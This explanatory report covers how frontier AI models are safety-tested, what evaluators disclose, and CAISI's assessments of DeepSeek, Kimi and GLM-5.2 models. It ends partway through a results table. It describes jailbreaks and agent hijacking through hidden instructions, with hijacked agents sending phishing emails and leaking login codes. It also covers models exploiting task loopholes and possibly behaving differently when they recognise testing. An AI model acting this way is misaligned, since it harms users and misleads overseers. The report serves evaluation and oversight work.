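# Safety evaluation of AI models from developers in different countries: testing, disclosure and accountability

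## Who tests AI models for safety, and what they publish

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm or help a person do it, and how well its safeguards work. The models tested are general-purpose ones such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They write text and computer code, and increasingly work as agents, using tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The tests mainly cover hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and unintended behaviour such as deceiving the user. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, a few are European, and no single body tests models from all of them.

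A third-party evaluation is a test by any body other than the developer, such as a government institute, a contractor or an independent group. Many governments now have such an institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in which they work on common methods, lists nine countries and the European Union as members, but not China. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In China, a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models under a separate system. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The US government had by then renamed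 CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name.

### From training to release

The tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, followed the usual order. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and its own staff test them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large developers, describes two stages, in which staff first assess what the model can do and then assess the protections. For GPT-5, the staff tests included long written questions on five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release, and attacks on five simulated computer networks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the published results in November 2025 and noted that OpenAI ran its final rounds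 of tests on the version it released. This matters because a model can change a good deal between an early checkpoint and the finished product.

OpenAI also invited outside groups to test the model before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they included METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology. The groups that tested hacking and biology used versions with and without safety protections. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

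Government institutes do not always test models, but when they do, they test in the same weeks. In a survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private groups, and that outside assessors of o3, an earlier model, received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed current practice and found that most third-party evaluators only ever get the access that anyone with an account has after a product's release. They also found that assessments tend to be one-off. Companies keep updating their systems, often without letting outsiders test them again, so a result can be out of date within weeks.

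### Capabilities, safeguards and who can switch them off

A capability evaluation might measure how convincingly a model can fake a warning text from someone's bank, with refusals reduced as far as possible. A safeguard evaluation would measure how reliably the service refuses to write the message, including when the tester disguises the request. A model may score high on both if it can write very convincing messages but almost always refuses to. Evaluators who confuse the two can mistake repeated refusals for a lack of capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators state how many samples were spoiled by refusals.

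The refusal can come from the model or from a filter around it. Safety training can lead the model to refuse to write the fraudulent bank message. This is a model-level safeguard, stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the model does write the message, a separate filter run by the host can detect the fraud and block the text before the user sees it, which is a system-level safeguard.

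Testers look for weaknesses in both by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or fail. One method is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Another is agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an agent from the user's task by hiding malicious instructions in a web page or email the agent will read.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals but not the host's filters. A tester can remove the refusals with further training, try as many attacks as the hardware allows, and inspect the model's internal states, all without asking the developer.

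A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host. Outsiders send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and receive only what the model and its filters let through. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these filters can hide the model's real capabilities, and that caps on requests may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. Only the developer can turn the filters off or supply a "helpful-only" version that answers everything. Developers frequently do this for CAISI, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies with such agreements.

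UK AISI gets early access to American models under voluntary agreements, which means the access can be withdrawn. According to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the press reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The minister responsible later said that testing was under way on the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

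An AI model can be hard to test even when its weights are open. While preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous skills in biology and hacking to estimate the worst case. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it, explaining that few organisations beyond the major labs have the equipment and expertise. Tests of downloaded weights also don't cover the filters that the developer runs around the same model in its own app.

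### How a red-teaming report comes about

Work on a report starts with deciding which model and which harms to cover, and what sort of claim the result should support. This choice of scope can mislead readers even when every finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues describe how an assessor might establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer.

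The developer and the outside evaluators then agree on access, usually in a confidential contract. Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can seldom design new tests or rerun the ones that failed, so finding no problems after a week is weak evidence that a model is safe.

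Questions and answers from public tests find their way into training data, so a model may score well from memory. Scale AI, a contractor, built its DualChem test with the American institute partly to avoid this, and keeps the data private. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the company's own results for about 30 models. Accuracy was roughly 50% in general and 67% for the best model. Most of the time, the models answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

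Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance, and it can change a score substantially. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI, which cites the experiment, rightly concludes that such a score describes the model's performance under that budget and is not an upper limit on what the model can do.

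Scoring a model's test results requires judgement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that a second language model often marks the answers in automated evaluations. A capable model can earn marks by exploiting a loophole in the task. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers rejected the successes that came from loopholes. A model may also change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, another independent group, found clear signs of this in 52% of samples when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but its good behaviour is harder to interpret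 because it may have known it was being tested. OpenAI reports both the METR and Apollo findings.

Developers usually read an evaluator's draft before it is published. This is reasonable because evaluators make factual mistakes and handle trade secrets, but the developer's power can go well beyond correction. One clause in the contract excerpts OpenAI has published requires the evaluator to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause as printed does not limit it to those grounds. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research from the confidentiality terms if the results come from a publicly released version. OpenAI's control is therefore greatest over tests of unreleased models, which could still affect the decision to release. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on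 the result.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats maximum transparency as the default, with an exception for weapons-related and hacking datasets and the details of jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute summarises this exception as "selective disclosure". Publishing such material would help attackers and spoil the tests for later use.

Published safety test results most often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests at release (some developers call it a model card). A technical report gives more detail about how the developer built the model and sometimes about the tests. Google described its hacking tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro across both documents. Evaluators may also publish their own accounts, as METR and Apollo Research have done. State institutes publish government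 reports under their own names, as CAISI did with its reports on Chinese models. Confidential filings go to a regulator, an agency or a company's board, and may include details that the public version omits. System cards vary in how much they disclose about outside testing. Brundage and colleagues observe, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors.

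### Testing, disclosure and accountability

In AI, testing, disclosure and accountability often occur without one another, though people tend to assume they go together. Testing means the evaluations someone ran, disclosure means what someone published, and accountability means that someone can demand an answer and impose a consequence.

CAISI has recently tested AI models without disclosing its findings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST said that its new agreements support testing in classified settings. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*, relayed accounts from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The Associated Press found that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Yet in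 October the British institute was still working with the US government to assess new models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

Disclosure without testing is harder to prove, because someone may have run a test without reporting it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of hacking tests in what DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published about R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max. Meta says in its Llama 4 model card that experts tested whether the model would help an attacker with chemical or biological weapons, but the card doesn't describe the methods or scope, so readers can't check the claim. OpenAI's release of its contract excerpts is a clearer example, because it told outsiders a good deal about how evaluations work but involved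 no testing.

Accountability is scarcer than testing or disclosure. An institute that tests under a voluntary agreement can report a fault, but the agreement gives it no power to hold back a release. Brundage and colleagues record that the American and British institutes found problems that developers fixed before launch, though fixing them was the developers' choice. Binding duties on developers come mainly from European Union law, state laws in California and New York, and Chinese rules. OpenAI's published contract terms place an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the evaluator.

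Accountability can also exist without testing or disclosure. A court may order a company to pay for harm from a product that nobody tested or documented. A regulator with strong powers may not do its own checking, either. America's Federal Aviation Administration could refuse to certify an aircraft, but it had delegated so much of the work that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues cite this case as a warning for AI. Congress limited the practice in 2020, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

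## The US government's reports on DeepSeek

CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. It could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an agreement because DeepSeek publishes their weights. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called this the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models. CAISI later published shorter reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

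The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of them. This instruction appears in a passage on free speech, next to a recommendation that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". That context helps explain why a standards institute examined models' answers about Chinese politics as well as how easily attackers can misuse the models.

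CAISI's wider brief also combines measurement with serving the national interest. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body. The duties that CAISI lists include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is a good reason to look closely at its methods, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

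### The models and how CAISI ran them

The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), 13 of which measured performance. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, some were public and others were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

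Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since the weights of the other three are not public. The difference between local and API access hardly matters for a maths problem but could matter a lot for a jailbreak, because DeepSeek's models had only their trained refusals, while a closed American model may also have had its host's filters. The results therefore don't measure how DeepSeek's own app would have done. They are more useful to a company that downloads V3.1 and builds a product on it, since that company gets only the bare weights.

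### A large gap in hacking and a small one in knowledge

NIST's main finding on capability was that the best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. CAISI republished most of these models' scores in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, and they are more uneven than that finding suggests. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
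|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real past bugs in open-source software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
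| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The "best U.S. model" is GPT-5 in five of these rows and Opus 4 in the other three. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on everything except hacking. It also beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics sets, and came within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro.

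NIST wrote that in software engineering and hacking the best US model "solves over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek's. This is a relative figure, which is easy to mistake for a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points. The gap was much larger on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1.

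CAISI also checked its agent tests for cheating and published a finding unfavorable to the American model. In three instances, GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by finding the solution online, while R1 and R1-0528 never had. But Cybench has 40 tasks, so these three instances could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's lead of more than 33.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

The safeguard results, including those for agent hijacking, were much worse for DeepSeek. AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI had experimented with earlier, shows how a hijacking test can work. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task and simulated tools in an imitation of, say, a bank or an office messaging system. The tester also hides a harmful instruction in the data the agent has to read, then records whether the agent follows it.

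The DeepSeek tests were run in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and leaked users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than "U.S. frontier models" to follow the malicious instructions.

A ratio like that depends heavily on the smaller number. If the American rate rose from 1% to 2%, the ratio would halve, though both rates are low. Press accounts of the full report give some of the underlying rates, which are easier to judge. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* puts V3.1's rate for phishing emails at 48% of hijacking attempts, against 0% for the leading US model. V3.1 was newer and more capable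 than R1-0528 but less secure.

CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Ticong reports similar rates of detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses, at 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

NIST's summary doesn't specify which American models the 8% covers, or which ones count as "frontier" in the hijacking result. "Frontier" suggests the most capable models, which would exclude gpt-oss, the only American model in the study that anyone can run, like DeepSeek's, without a host's filters. If the 8% includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist this technique well, and the fault lies in how DeepSeek trained its models. If it covers only closed models, the comparison mixes the effects of training and any filters, and some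 of the gap may have nothing to do with DeepSeek.

### Party narratives and the cost of a finished task

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese. It counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the US models. Ticong gives fairly low rates for one dataset, with V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, and the American models at 2 to 3%. The pattern must come from training, since CAISI ran the weights without DeepSeek's app. One would also expect it from a company that has to follow Chinese content rules.

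One US model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. The result surprised people who knew DeepSeek as the cheap option. The comparison covers the total cost of completing a task, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or retries. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, incorrectly reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, V3.1 costs about 54% more.

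### Lutnick's statement and the technical text

In the statement NIST published with the results, Lutnick called the report "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was far more guarded in its own text. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimer that including models doesn't "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called its findings preliminary and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

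"Dominates" fairly describes the hacking and jailbreak results, but it makes little sense for MMLU-Pro, where the models are almost level. The claim about "foreign AI" goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign company. Lutnick and NIST both use the word "adversary", NIST in describing CAISI's tasks, but it refers to the developer's country. A model can be easy to hijack without anyone having designed it to harm its users, and CAISI reported no evidence of such a design.

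The political account of the findings spread more widely than the disclaimers. Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* that OpenAI and Anthropic beat Chinese models across all 19 benchmarks, although NIST had claimed only "almost every" one. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the findings were "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company.

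### Eric Hartford's criticism

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals, and says so in the essay. He overstates his case, but some of his objections are good.

Hartford is most persuasive on data. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends their prompts to servers in China. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them locally sends nothing, and someone who uses a third-party host has to trust that host. NIST counted downloads as evidence that Chinese AI was spreading and warned about national security on the same page, so a reader could easily conclude that the downloaded models spy on people. Hartford is right that CAISI found no backdoor and no data theft.

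However, CAISI did not report any among its headline findings, which are about hijacking and jailbreaks. Running the weights locally protects against neither. An agent on a company's own server can still read an email containing malicious instructions and forward the company's passwords. Hartford more or less concedes this when he advises developers to test any model for weaknesses and add their own filters.

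Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. He argues that open models generally have fewer layers of protection, so a fair comparison would have shown that the problem isn't specific to DeepSeek. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which Hartford himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he offers no measurements. But one American open-weight model isn't enough to separate the effect of the developer from the effect of openness. For that, CAISI would have needed to test several open models from several countries with the same attacks.

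He attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. He may well be right, but a company that chooses DeepSeek's model still gets one that answered 94% of the malicious requests. A better defence is that other developers can make an open-weight model safer. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University have produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei claims blocks nearly all common threats.

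The objection on politics is sound, because CAISI scored answers to questions about China against Chinese government narratives and ran no equivalent test for US government narratives. The result supports the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government narratives more often than American models do, but it can't show which model is more neutral overall.

CAISI compared the cost of completed work, so Hartford is wrong to write that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token." He is also wrong that CAISI gave no methodology. Daily Security Review notes that CAISI explained in the report why it paired V3.1 with a smaller US model and admitted the limits of that choice.

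He also objects to the private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results. This is a real drawback, especially when the tester's government has a stake in the outcome. But DeepSeek also trailed on two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and Ticong reports that the jailbreak prompts were public as well. Outsiders can therefore check much of the report. The private tests matter much more in CAISI's later work on V4.

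### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot AI released it, and published the results in December. It found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, where both models scored 40%, and on SWE-bench Verified, where Kimi scored less than two points higher. But Kimi gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, and its 93.1% on the SMT mathematics set was higher than GPT-5's score.

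The tone had changed since September. CAISI described "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies working at the frontier of open-weight models, and did not mention adversaries.

Kimi's answers to political questions varied widely by language. They matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of these matches. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

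CAISI also reported that few people had adopted Kimi. A month after release, it had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Gpt-oss therefore had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, which fits poorly with September's warning about the spread of Chinese models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

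In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that the model's capabilities lagged the frontier by about eight months. CAISI combined the results of a set of tests into this estimate using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from exam research.

Suppose two students sit different papers. One gets 60% on a hard paper and the other 80% on an easy one, and the raw marks don't show who is better. Item response theory looks at which students solved which questions, and from that estimates an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question at the same time. CAISI treats the AI models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, in which the probability *p* that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

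*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The further capability exceeds difficulty, the closer the probability of success gets to 1. CAISI finds the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results together, giving each of five subject areas equal weight.

It then reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds about 91% of the time. The same lead makes less difference on an easy task, where it might raise the success rate from 90% to about 99%.

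V4 scored 800 on this scale, plus or minus 28. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. So on a task that V4 solves half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI converted differences in score into months by plotting the scores of the leading US and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a trend line for each country. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

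#### What a single number leaves out

The method assumes that one number can describe how capable a model is. The scores from the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4 don't fit this assumption well. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of them, including all three mathematics sets, but came out 199 points behind overall. It lost badly on other kinds of task, scoring 32% against 46% in hacking, 44% against 60% on PortBench (a test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language), and 46% against 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

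The equal weighting makes V4's losses in hacking and abstract reasoning count for more, because each had only one of the nine benchmarks while mathematics had three. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the mathematics benchmarks, and a buyer who wants a model for mathematics could reasonably conclude that V4 isn't behind. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to estimate the results of the rest.

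*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) had made the general objection two weeks before the V4 report. Though mainly about a different index, it argued that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which capabilities the models cover. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians developed the standard methods. An exam board may have data from thousands of students, while CAISI had 35 models. The margin of 28 points reflects uncertainty within the statistical model, but not the possibility that that model is the wrong one.

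CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead" China's by roughly eight months, but that figure may not be stable. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe the same result as a growing gap.

#### Two months, five months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. These results differ from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. V4 did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and worse on several it left out, including the hacking set, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built the hacking set and PortBench. PortBench isn't public, and outsiders have had only limited access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used.

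This pattern could have arisen because DeepSeek picked the benchmarks on which V4 did best, or because V4 learned from public test questions in its training data. Private tests are the best defence against the second problem, which makes Hartford's objection weaker than it looks. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from picking the ones on which V4 did badly.

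A third possibility is that CAISI's set-up didn't suit V4. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. But PortBench and the hacking set test agents, where the surrounding software and the token budget can change the score, so matching a result on science questions doesn't show that V4 performed as well as it could on the agent tests. CAISI used the same agent software and budgets for all the models, which is fair in one sense but may still suit some models better than others. Outsiders can't do much to settle this until CAISI publishes its promised description of PortBench.

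Britain's AI Security Institute found V4 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on 70 narrow hacking tasks with five attempts at each. This doesn't contradict the eight-month figure, which covers five subject areas rather than hacking alone. But hacking is one of V4's weakest areas in CAISI's tests, which would suggest a longer lag there. The choice of tasks and the number of attempts probably explain much of the difference.

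#### V4 against GPT-5.4 mini on cost

CAISI's conclusion about cost had reversed since September. V4 cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with the difference ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

This result depends on which American model CAISI compared with V4. CAISI ruled out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This was a hard test for DeepSeek, since V4 had to beat the cheapest American model of similar quality, but it doesn't help a buyer deciding between V4 and GPT-5.5. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. It excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

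Still, a report meant only to discredit DeepSeek would be unlikely to include this finding. The finding suggests that September's cost result was specific to V3.1 and prices at the time, and that Hartford's charge of pure advocacy doesn't fit CAISI's later work.

#### No safeguard tests for V4

The three reports covered quite different ground.

| Models | Published | Capabilities | Cost | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Political content |
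|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The eight-month gap therefore measures only capability. Neither follow-up shows whether Kimi or V4 resists hijacking better than R1-0528. The September figures are not reliable evidence about those two models, because a developer can completely change a model's refusals from one version to the next. CAISI assessed safeguards again in its later evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

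## The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI assessed safeguards again, this time for GLM-5.2, a model from a different Chinese company, Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the Beijing company, formerly called Zhipu AI, in 2019. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June. Within days, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work and had won praise in Silicon Valley. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

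CAISI's assessment was less positive. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and level in hacking with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

An appendix to CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes how CAISI ran each model and which safeguards it left on. Several of the results are easy to misread without these details.

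### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did the same with DeepSeek's model, and used APIs to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. It did not use Z.ai's API or other companies' hosted versions of GLM-5.2, and it cautions that testing those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host may add filters, insert its own instructions into every conversation or run a compressed copy of the model.

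CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself, using a compressed version called FP8. This version stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the 16 used in the full version, FP16, which halves the memory the weights take up but can make the model slightly less accurate. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. As evidence, it cites a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. To check that neither the compression nor a mistake in the set-up had weakened the model, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond in science and AIME 2026 in mathematics, and reproduced both scores.

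This is a sensible check, but as with DeepSeek V4, a match on self-contained questions is weak evidence about the agent tests. In CAISI's main hacking test the model works through as many as 300 messages, and faults that are harmless in a short answer may add up. Z.ai had also published coding results, which would have allowed a closer check, but CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' anyway, probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets.

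CAISI also made some effort to get good results from the Chinese model. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, and in mathematics it used a Z.ai prompt with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, one of the mathematics sets, which put it second of the five models, but a drop of 5% would have put it last.

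The agents had fixed budgets of one million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI counted each token a model wrote as 1 and each new token it read as 0.23, then added 0.02 for every token of input, including repeats. An agent usually rereads its whole history at every step, so if all tokens had counted equally, rereading would have used up most of the budget.

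### Filters off in one set of tests and on in the other

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access) without system-level safeguards. For the hijacking and safeguard tests, it used the public versions of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which include filters. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, because a company that downloads the weights doesn't get any.

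| Tests | Closed US models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Trained refusals on, filters off | Trained refusals on, no filters |
| Hijacking and safeguards | Trained refusals on, filters on | Trained refusals on, no filters |

The capability comparison is therefore fairly even. Trained refusals could still have lowered any model's scores somewhat, but they can't have lowered GLM-5.2's much in exploit development, where CAISI found that it never refused.

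However, the public can't use the American models in that form. Someone who wants help with an attack has to choose between a stronger model with filters and a weaker one without them, so GLM-5.2's capability scores may understate how useful it is to that person.

The safeguard comparison tests a finished American product against the weights of a Chinese model alone, so it can't isolate the effect of Z.ai's safety training. As in the DeepSeek tests, the results apply to companies that host the weights themselves, not to the developer's own app. The appendix is an improvement on NIST's summary of the DeepSeek tests, which omitted most of the configuration.

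### Results by domain

| Domain | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | ExploitBench | 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| Cyber capability | CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles | 39.3%, against 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5 |
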